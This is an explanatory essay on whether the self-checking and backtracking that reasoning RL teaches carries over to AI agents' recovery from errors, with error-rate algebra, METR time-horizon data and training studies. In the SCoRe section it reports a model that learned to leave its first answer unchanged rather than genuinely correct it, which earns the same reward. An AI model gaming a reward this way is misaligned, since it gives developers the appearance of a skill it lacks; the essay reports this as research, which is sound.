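# Do reasoning models and AI agents correct their mistakes in the same way? Backtracking, self-checking and error recovery

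## The claim to be judged, and what would count for or against it

Some language models now find and fix their own mistakes without human help. Reasoning models do this in the text they write while working out an answer, for example when a model solving an equation substitutes its result back in and finds that the two sides differ. AI agents, which are language models that operate software over many steps, do it during a task, for example when an agent repairs a change it made that stopped a program from running. One influential argument is that these are the same skill. If this is right, training models to reason better about maths and code also produces agents that can work alone for longer, whether or not developers intend it.

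### Reasoning models and agents

A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408 before giving its answer. In 2024 developers began to get much better chains of thought by using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In reasoning RL the model writes a chain of thought for a self-contained problem and earns a reward if its final answer is correct. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, gives the recipe: show the model a problem with a verifiable answer, have it write out its reasoning, adjust it towards what it did if the answer is correct, and repeat. In this simple form nobody grades the steps in between, so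 if the model learns to check its work, that is because checking leads to more right answers.

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a model might try 30 × 4 = 120, find no way to get from there to 32 using 25 and 3, go back to the start, and eventually reach (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used this game in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* to study what small models learn from reasoning RL. The habits they tracked included self-verification, in which a model checks a result it has already produced ("Let's verify this result by..."), and backtracking, in which it abandons an approach and returns to an earlier point to try another ("This approach won't work because...").

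Researchers at OpenAI saw backtracking while building o1, the company's first reasoning model. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalls reading chains of thought in which a model got stuck and wrote "Wait, this is wrong. Let me take a step back". He had doubted that a system that only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) would do this.

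An agent is a model run in a loop: it acts through tools, sees the results and acts again. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass, for example, lists the files, opens one, edits it, runs the test, reads the error and edits again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. In agentic RL, the model acts over many turns in an environment with tools, and the reward depends on the outcome of the whole run, such as whether the test passes at the end.

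Commercial models have come to combine the two kinds of training. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, points out that o1-preview could not use tools, while o3, released about half a year later, could use them during its chain of thought. Comparing an old commercial model with a new one therefore rarely isolates the effect of reasoning RL.

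The usual measure of how much an agent can do alone is its time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The evaluation group METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which put o3 at about 110 minutes. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier models had passed 16 hours by September 2026. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the figure includes any recovery the agent makes on its own during a run. It does not separate success that came from recovering from success that came from making fewer mistakes.

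### One mistake in two settings

A model solving 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 might expand the bracket as 5 − 2x − 6, where the last sign should be a plus, and get x = −1. If it then substitutes −1 into the original equation, the left side is 13 rather than 1. It can then reread its lines, find the wrong sign, and redo the expansion to get x = 5.

Kwa and colleagues describe a real agent run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from 2024, debugged a small amount of Python. The agent put new code in the wrong place. It then tried several times to insert the code in the right place with *sed*, a command-line tool for editing text, but these attempts produced indentation errors and duplicate copies of a method. Finally, it rewrote the whole file from scratch, which worked. In a run on the same task, an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, introduced a misplaced backslash and never fixed it despite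 many attempts.

Error recovery in an agent means noticing that something has gone wrong and getting back to a state from which the task can succeed. It can be split into five steps: noticing the error, locating its cause, deciding to abandon the approach, undoing the damage, and resuming the task. The last four make up repair. The table shows the two mistakes at each step.

| Step | Sign error in a chain of thought | Wrong edit in a coding task |
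|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The model has to decide to check; substitution then settles the matter | An error message may announce the problem, or nothing may |
| Locating the cause | Reread a few lines, all in view | Trace a symptom to an edit that may lie many actions back, in a file the agent must reopen |
| Deciding to abandon the approach | Costs a few lines of text | May cost hours of work, and patching often looks cheaper |
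| Undoing the damage | Nothing to undo | Restore the file and remove the duplicates; some actions allow no undoing |
| Resuming | Carry on from the last correct line | Carry on from a state that may differ from what the agent expects |

When a model reasons in writing, everything it has done is in its context, the text it can take into account when it writes the next word. A wrong line stays there and may mislead the model later, but it changes nothing in the outside world. An agent gets its evidence from what its tools return, and its context is long and may no longer include the start of the run. Its actions also affect the world, and some can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no copy. Repairing a mistake takes further actions, which can make matters worse, as happened with the duplicate methods.

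Reasoning models and agents differ more in how they notice mistakes than the table suggests. In the same interview as Lightman, Brown explains that longer thinking is appealing because recognising a solution can be easier than producing one. A Sudoku, for example, is hard to fill in but easy to check. Maths problems with short answers are often like that, and developers choose problems for reasoning RL partly because a program can check them. In agent tasks, some errors are loud, meaning that they produce an error message, while others are quiet and look like normal results, such as an edit to the wrong configuration file that hasn't broken anything yet. Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they tested often had trouble telling whether a solution was right when they had no unit tests or other easy way to verify it.

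The five steps form a chain, and there is some evidence that partial recovery helps little. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in agent runs, found that runs with complete recovery finished the task more often, while runs with partial recovery did about as well as runs with none. This is a correlation, and a hard task could cause both the partial recovery and the failure. Still, it is the result we would expect if an agent gains nothing by noticing its mistake and then only half-restoring the file.

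### The argument in premises

The argument circulates in pieces, and its defenders seldom write down every step. A version that can be tested looks like this:

1. Reasoning RL makes a model better at noticing mistakes in its chain of thought and at abandoning approaches that are failing.
2. Errors that an agent fails to repair are a main limit on the length of task it can complete.
3. A model that has become better at correcting its chain of thought also becomes better at correcting its actions when it runs as an agent.
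4. The other things an agent needs, such as competent tool use, are already in place or easy to add.
5. Therefore reasoning RL lengthens an agent's time horizon, even if nobody trains the model to act as an agent.

The second premise follows from arithmetic, since a small chance of error at each step compounds over a long run. The argument depends most on the third premise, because the first two could both be true of a model that checks its algebra carefully but runs the same broken command ten times.

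One reason to expect the third premise to hold is that imitation gives a model few examples of recovering from mistakes. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* describes how the researcher Stéphane Ross trained a neural network to play a racing game by having it watch him drive. He drove well, so nearly all his examples showed the car in the middle of the road. When the network drifted towards the edge, it drove off because it had seldom seen what to do there. A model that only imitates finished human text is in a similar position, since writers usually delete their false starts. RL lets the model practise from the bad positions that its own mistakes create.

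But the bad positions in reasoning RL are botched derivations, and a model trained only on maths problems has never had to recover from a half-edited repository. If practice in the particular situation is what counts, Ross's car is a reason to expect agentic RL to teach recovery, but also to doubt that reasoning RL will. The third premise needs training to form a more general habit of checking whether things are going as they should, which then works on any material.

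### Who has advanced it

The statement closest to the whole argument is an early one, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which appeared three months before o1. He observed that models had little chance to learn long-horizon error correction from the internet, which contains almost no records of someone's complete train of thought over a month-long project. He suggested that the gap might be small: "Perhaps a small amount of RL helps a model learn to error correct", make plans and search over solutions, which would let it take on long projects. But he also thought that a model would need to absorb the background a new employee picks up and to use a computer as people do, so on his account the fourth premise did not yet hold in 2024.

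The first premise comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1. It states that through reinforcement learning the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try a different approach when the current one fails. The capability results in the post come mainly from exams, question sets and programming contests, so they are evidence about reasoning but not about long agent runs. OpenAI ranks AI systems on five levels, with human-level problem solving at level two and independent agents at level three. A week after the post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and said that level two "enables level three relatively quickly", as Axios reported in *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). The quoted remark states the argument's conclusion without its premises and does not mention error correction.

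The best-known support for the second premise comes from Kwa and colleagues, who think that time horizons have grown mainly because newer models are more reliable, adjust better after a mistake, reason more soundly and use tools more competently. Two details in their account complicate its use in the wider argument. They date the improvement in recovering from mistakes to GPT-4o, the model OpenAI used as the non-reasoning baseline for o1, so recovery improved before reasoning RL arrived. And o1 seemed to them to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback from the environment and "generally acting as an agent", so they gave it a different harness.

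That harness makes one of their comparisons hard to interpret. They read failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and by o1, and found that o1 repeated failed actions far less often. The GPT-4 agent ran a simple loop, generating one command and executing it. For o1, the harness had the model propose six commands at each step, three of them ignoring its current plan, then score all six twice and execute the best. This procedure could reduce repetition in almost any model. Some of the improvement may come from o1 itself, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

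Another argument rests on timing. 80,000 Hours writes that time horizons doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months once developers applied RL. The faster pace agrees with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 re-estimate that found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. But over the same period developers also trained models on agent tasks and improved their harnesses. The trend fits the argument, but it would look the same if agentic RL alone had caused the speedup.

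In Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, Matthew Barnett instead forecast that superhuman performance on abstract problems with easy-to-check answers would come first, and reliable computer-using agents only significantly later. Coding agents became widely useful in early 2026, a little over a year after o1. Whether that counts as "relatively quickly" or "significantly later" is a matter of judgment, and in any case developers spent part of that time training agents directly.

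### Resemblance, transfer and shared mechanism

The claim that reasoning models and agents correct mistakes "in the same way" may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

**Resemblance** is the claim that the behaviours look alike, and transcripts are enough to support it. The model that writes "Wait, this is wrong" about its algebra and the agent that says it will rewrite *base_model.py* completely are plainly doing comparable things. Researchers can also count such episodes, as Gandhi and colleagues did by having another language model label them. But counting phrases can miss checking that isn't put into words. Late in training, one of their models still checked its attempts but stopped commenting on the failed ones, and tried one combination after another until something worked. The phrases can also appear without effective checking, as when a model writes "let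 me double-check" and then repeats its error.

The third premise is a claim about **transfer**, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on the other, and only an experiment on training can settle it. The experiment would take two copies of one base model, give one of them reasoning RL and no agent training, place both in the same harness and in the same situation just after an error, and count how often each recovers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) ran a similar test for agentic RL. It collected 191 partial runs containing a faulty tool call, 100 from the base model and 91 from the trained one, and had both models take the next action from each. The base model corrected the call in 27.2% of cases and the trained model in 41.4%. Both models faced identical errors, so the difference cannot come from the trained model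 having made easier mistakes. A test of the third premise would replace the trained model with one given only reasoning RL. If that model recovered about as often as the base model, the result would count heavily against the argument.

A positive gap would not be enough to show that error correction has carried over, because a model that has become better at Python will write better fixes even if it is no better at catching errors. The experiment should therefore also measure how often each copy succeeds from a clean start. If reasoning RL raises that rate as much as it raises the recovery rate, the model has probably carried over coding skill. Models that reconsider their work also sometimes ruin correct answers, and a test that contained only errors would miss this and give a high score to an agent that doubts everything. *The Ineliminable Anchor* recommends recording spoiled answers alongside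 repaired ones.

The strongest claim, **shared mechanism**, is that the same internal components cause error correction in both written reasoning and agent runs. Evidence for it has to come from inside the model. Researchers might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as correctness from the model's activations. If a probe trained on maths solutions also detected errors in agent runs, that would show that similar information is present in both settings, but not that the model acts on it. To test whether it does, researchers need to intervene on the activations. Suppose they find a steering vector, a direction added to the activations, that makes a model stop backtracking in maths. If the mechanism is shared, the same vector should make an agent persist with failing commands without impairing its ability to write correct code when nothing has gone wrong.

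Similar wording in the two kinds of transcript doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Language models learn their wording from people, who say "wait, that's not right" about both sums and software, so two separate processes inside a model could produce the same sentence. The triggers may also differ. A chain of thought gives no error message, so the model has to suspect a mistake on its own, whereas an agent is often told of the failure by the tool. Some of an agent's apparent persistence or flexibility may even come from the harness, as it may have with o1.

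Transfer also doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because reasoning RL could help agents in some other way, such as by making them plan better. Someone deciding whether it is possible to advance reasoning while holding back autonomy may not need to know the mechanism, because transfer by any mechanism makes that harder. A developer would need to know it to judge whether one ability could be removed and the other kept.

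All three claims can also be true of some steps in a recovery and false of others. Reasoning RL gives a model much practice in noticing errors, locating them and abandoning a faulty approach, but none in undoing actions, because there is nothing to undo in text. So if the argument is right about error correction in particular, an agent should gain most on quiet errors whose evidence is already in the context, and least where it has to restore something it has changed. Equal gains on every step would suggest that the training had improved something broader than error correction.

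## Calculating how much error recovery lengthens an agent's run

The argument's second premise is that unrepaired errors are a main limit on the length of task an agent can complete. Simple algebra shows how severe that limit would be without recovery and how far recovery could relax it.

### When nothing gets repaired

Take an agent that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects anything, so that a single wrong step ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability p², and n steps with probability pⁿ. Its horizon at a success rate s is the number of steps at which pⁿ has fallen to s. Taking logarithms gives:

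n = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and draws the optimistic conclusion that horizons can grow exponentially even as gains in step accuracy shrink. An agent that is right on 99% of steps has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the horizon to 138 steps, and another quarter of a percentage point doubles it again.

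Repairing half of its mistakes would lengthen an agent's run as much as making half as many, so a rising horizon does not by itself show that recovery has improved.

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. He argued that each token a language model writes has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the answer, a 5,000-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time.

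Reasoning models often reach the right answer after long chains of thought. Sinha and colleagues name two assumptions that their formula shares with LeCun's argument: every step has the same, independent chance of being right, and the model never corrects itself. The second assumption doesn't hold for reasoning models, which can write a wrong sign in line three, correct it in line nine and still reach the right answer. LeCun's argument still applies to errors that can't be undone, such as an agent emailing the wrong customer. The first assumption also fails, because Sinha and colleagues found that models grow less accurate as their own errors pile up in the context (self-conditioning). A run without recovery can therefore go worse than the formula predicts.

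### Adding recovery to the formula

Call a wrong step a slip, and let e be the chance of one, so that e = 1 − p. Let d be the chance that the agent notices a slip, and r the chance that it repairs a slip it has noticed. A slip does lasting damage if the agent misses it, which happens with probability 1 − d, or notices it and fails to fix it, with probability d(1 − r). These add up to 1 − dr, so the chance that any given step ruins the task is:

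e(1 − dr)

Replacing 1 − p with e(1 − dr) gives a 50% horizon of roughly 0.693 / [e(1 − dr)], so recovery multiplies the horizon by 1/(1 − dr). The table shows the results for an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps.

| Slips noticed (d) | Noticed slips repaired (r) | All slips repaired (dr) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | n/a | 0% | 69 steps |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 73 steps |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 126 steps |
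| 50% | 100% | 50% | 138 steps |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 346 steps |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 693 steps |

Each further increase in the recovery rate lengthens the run by more. Raising the rate from 0% to 10% lengthens the run by about a ninth, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles it. The benefit of a given amount of transfer from reasoning RL therefore depends heavily on how well the agent already recovers. If the correction rates from the agentic RL test described earlier, 27.2% before training and 41.4% after, held for all of a model's slips, training would lengthen its horizon by 24%. This is only a rough estimate because the test covered only faulty tool calls.

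An agent can't repair an error it hasn't noticed, so even perfect repair can't multiply the horizon by more than 1/(1 − d). With d at 5%, that is a gain of about 5%. Poor repair sets a similar ceiling of 1/(1 − r), but for quiet errors the bottleneck is more likely to be noticing. Suppose half of an agent's errors are loud, and it notices all of those and 5% of the quiet ones. If it repairs 90% of the errors it notices, its horizon is about 131 steps. Perfect repair would raise this only to 146, while noticing half of the quiet errors, with repair still at 90%, would raise it to 213. This favours the argument to some extent, because reasoning RL gives a model practice in noticing errors unprompted.

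The formula leaves out the steps that repairs take. If each repair takes c extra steps, the agent spends about e × dr × c extra steps for every step of progress. At a slip rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 90%, ten-step repairs make the run about 10% longer. But an agent that notices an early mistake very late may have to redo a hundred steps. If every repair took that long, the agent would spend about 0.9 extra steps for every step of progress.

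### When more checking stops helping

An agent that checks its work will sometimes doubt a step that was right. Let f be the chance of such a false alarm on a correct step, and h the chance that the needless revision spoils the work for good. Since nearly all steps are correct, the chance that a step ruins the task becomes approximately:

e(1 − dr) + fh

The agent that recovers from 90% of its mistakes has a horizon of 693 steps. If it also raises a false alarm on one correct step in fifty, and ruins the work in a tenth of those cases, its horizon drops to about 231 steps. That is still more than three times its horizon without checking.

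The same habit hurts a more careful agent. An agent that makes mistakes on only 0.1% of its steps has a horizon of 693 steps if it never checks its work. With the same 90% recovery rate and the same false alarms, its horizon falls to about 330 steps, because it has few real errors to catch but as many correct steps to spoil as before. Training that simply makes a model doubt itself more could therefore help a weak agent but harm a strong one.

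A stricter check catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms. It helps as long as r times the extra errors caught exceeds h times the extra false alarms. If an agent repairs 90% of the errors it notices and spoils 10% of the correct steps it revises, the limit is nine extra false alarms per extra error caught. If it repairs half and spoils a quarter, the limit is two.

Repeated checking reaches this limit quickly. Suppose that each pass over a step catches half of the remaining errors, that repair always works, and that each pass raises a false alarm on 1% of correct steps, a tenth of which the agent then spoils. With a slip rate of 1%, the horizon is 69 steps without checking and 116, 154 and 163 steps with one, two and three passes. It falls to 150 with a fourth. Real agents would probably reach the turning point sooner, because a model that misreads something on the first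 pass is likely to misread it again on the second. Needless checks also use up steps, which matters when a run has a fixed budget.

### Why a learner needs to practise on its own mistakes

The formulas take d and r as given, but research on imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert, helps explain where d and r come from. Stéphane Ross, whose driving network ran off the track because it had been trained only on examples of good driving, analysed the problem with his adviser, Drew Bagnell. They showed that the number of bad steps can grow with the square of the length of the run.

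Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert also encountered. After a mistake, it is in a situation the expert never encountered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. In a run of T steps, a mistake at the first step then means T bad steps, a mistake at the second means T − 1, and so on. Adding these up and multiplying by ε gives about εT²/2. With ε at 0.1%, that is about 5 bad steps in a run of 100 and nearly 20 in a run of 200.

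Understanding AI describes the remedy, a method called DAgger. Ross let the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its position, steering back towards the middle whenever the car drifted. He retrained the network on these corrections before each new lap. It learned to stay on the track within a few laps, whereas a network trained only on his own driving still drove off after many laps.

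With this kind of training, the number of bad steps grows linearly with the length of the run, because the learner now has a low error rate in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and one mistake no longer sets off a string of others. If getting back on course takes at most u steps, the total is about uεT. With u at 5, that is an average of half a bad step in a run of 100 steps and one in a run of 200. If a mistake can't be undone, u is the number of steps left in the run, and the total again grows with the square of T. Training on one's own mistakes therefore helps most when they can be undone, which is always the case in a chain of thought but only sometimes for an agent.

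Experts could not correct every mistake a language model might make, so developers needed automatic feedback, which RL supplies. Understanding AI argues that o1 could not have worked without RL, because a model trained purely by imitation becomes more likely to go wrong with every token it adds. Reasoning RL and agentic RL both train a model on sequences it produced itself, so there is good reason to expect both to teach it to recover from its mistakes. But the linear bound assumes a low error rate in the situations the learner will actually meet, so it does not guarantee that a model trained on faulty derivations will recover as well when it faces half-edited repositories.

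### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon counts human working time rather than steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has the agent attempt every task six times, and fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

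P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the fraction is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants work whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

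The first five values below come from METR's January 2026 estimates. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
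| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with harder tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

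These numbers are imprecise. METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it warned that its older task suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that suite rated at eight hours or more, and most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

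METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, so an agent can often find out whether its work is right. When the criteria are less clear, d is probably lower. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam analyzed company data on real tasks and put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would have given values 33 and 41 times as high. Agents may notice fewer of their mistakes on real tasks, which could explain part of that gap, but so could missing background knowledge.

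### Whether the failure rate stays constant

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's results fit the simple formula, with human minutes in place of steps. On this account, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. Its 50% horizon then works like a half-life, so it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long as the horizon. If the failure rate is constant, the multiplier 1/(1 − dr) would apply to real horizons measured in human time. Agents could still be recovering from errors, because e(1 − dr) is constant whenever e, d and r are.

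Under Ord's proposal, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 25%, which is close given how noisy the data are. However, *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a reply from someone who had worked on METR's measure, points out that agents' fitted failure rate falls as a task goes on. The difference between a constant and a falling rate is large for anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes if its failure rate were constant. If the rate fell just fast enough to reproduce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two values, the 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes.

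A falling failure rate may mean that agents recover better as they go along, but it can also arise without any change in the agent. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the surviving runs are mostly on easier tasks. The comparison with people is ambiguous in the same way. In Kwa and colleagues' data, human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than a fifth of the time on tasks of around twelve hours. A constant failure rate would give a success rate of only 0.4% on the longer tasks. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but he also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

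Human minutes may be a poor stand-in for steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, even though a constant failure rate per minute would give a 30-minute task fifteen times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a model could do the first without becoming much better at recovering from errors.

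Agents may also fail long tasks for reasons other than accumulated mistakes. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* accepts random failures as part of the explanation, but adds that long tasks call for more judgment and specialised knowledge, differ more from what models saw in training, and require models to manage time and resources. Only some of these involve error recovery. An agent that keeps pursuing a failing approach, which the piece lists under poor management of resources, has failed to recover from an error, while an agent that doesn't know enough cryptography for its task lacks knowledge.

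METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR ran the model repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run independently had an even chance of success, six runs of a task would all end the same way for only about one task in 32. Most of the variation therefore lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task, so random slips are unlikely to be the main cause of failure.

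GPT-5 passes about a third of these tasks in some runs and fails them in others. If better recovery turned all of those failed runs into successes, its overall success rate would rise from about a half to about two-thirds. Any further gain would have to come from tasks that it fails every time. On some of those, it may lack knowledge that checking can't supply. On others, it may make the same error in every run without noticing, and better error detection would help.

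## Establishing what reasoning training teaches about checking and backtracking

An agent that makes the same error in every run without noticing needs better error detection. The argument's first premise is that reasoning RL teaches models to detect errors better and to abandon failing approaches readily. It isn't obvious how rewarding only the final answer could teach this.

### How a reward for the answer reinforces a check

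Take a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 2, 5 and 7 and a target of 24. Suppose a model samples two solutions:

- **Solution A:** 7 × 5 = 35, and 35 − 2 = 33. The answer is 7 × 5 − 2.
- **Solution B:** 7 × 5 = 35, and 35 − 2 = 33. That is 33, not 24, so try adding first. 5 + 7 = 12, and 12 × 2 = 24. The answer is (5 + 7) × 2.

Solution A receives a reward of 0 and solution B a reward of 1. A common version of RL subtracts the average reward, 0.5, which leaves A with −0.5 and B with +0.5. It then adjusts the model to make each token of B more likely in its context and each token of A less likely, in proportion to these scores.

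Both solutions open with the same words, so training's two effects on the probability of those words cancel. After "33", Solution A goes straight to its answer, and training makes that continuation less likely. Solution B compares 33 with the target, 24, and training makes the comparison more likely, although nobody has labelled it as a good step. Training also makes any idle remark in B more likely, but over thousands of puzzles idle remarks appear about as often in wrong solutions as in right ones, so the effects on them roughly cancel. Comparisons with the target appear more often in right solutions, so they become more likely overall.

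This only works if the model already sometimes compares its total with the target, since training can't reinforce a step that never appears in a sample. Training also rewards solutions that don't need the check. Suppose a solution C goes directly to 5 + 7 = 12 and 12 × 2 = 24. The average reward is now two-thirds, so B and C score +1/3 each and A scores −2/3. The bad opening, 7 × 5 = 35, gets −2/3 from A and +1/3 from B, so it becomes rarer, and the model has fewer occasions to use the check even as the same update strengthens it.

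### When training for right answers fails to teach correction

Before reasoning models appeared, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that language models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried.

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem and tried to reduce it through training. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, answer competition maths problems. They then told it that its answer might contain an error and asked it to revise, without saying whether the answer was right. The table shows the results as percentages of all problems.

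| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| RL on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | not given | not given |
| SCoRe, their method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

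Imitation hardly increased the number of wrong answers the model fixed, partly because the examples contained the untrained model's mistakes and the trained model made different ones. The same kind of mismatch sent Ross's car off the road. RL avoids this mismatch, but RL on single answers improved the model's first attempts, and revision still made its answers worse overall.

Rewarding the revised answer didn't solve the problem either. The first and revised answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow. Instead of learning to correct its mistakes, the model had learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does.

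SCoRe sets its rewards so that correcting an answer is the better strategy. In the first stage, the model is rewarded for its revised answer and penalized if its first answers drift from those of the untrained model, so it has to increase its reward by revising well. In the second stage, both answers are rewarded, and the revision also gets a bonus proportional to its reward minus the first answer's. The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer and negative when it spoils a right one. The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

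In maths, revision went from lowering the score by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues trained a different Gemini model, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers. Fixes rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems, while spoiled answers fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

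These experiments show that RL can raise accuracy without teaching correction, but they don't refute the premise. Kumar and colleagues studied corrections made in a separate turn, after a complete answer. A reasoning model corrects itself before it answers, so its reward depends on whether the correction succeeds. As long as the problems are hard enough that the model starts badly fairly often, solutions like B should keep appearing and earning the reward.

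### The "aha moment" and the word "wait"

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek seemed to show that reinforcement learning (RL) could teach a model to reconsider its work without example solutions to imitate. It trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the rewards covered only whether the answer was correct and the format of the response. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark this behaviour.

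The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence about what RL does alone, because DeepSeek trained it on thousands of example chains of thought before applying RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek added this step because R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and mixed languages.

Research soon cast doubt on whether RL had created the habit of self-reflection, even in R1-Zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, on 500 maths questions and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) likewise points to an attempted replication in which self-reflection was present at the very start of training.

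The most thorough study of how models come to use the word "wait" is *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It examined 18 base models that did not habitually use the word and were then trained with RL on maths. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote "wait". One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% on a standard maths test and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up the word when developers trained them to imitate reasoning models' chains of thought.

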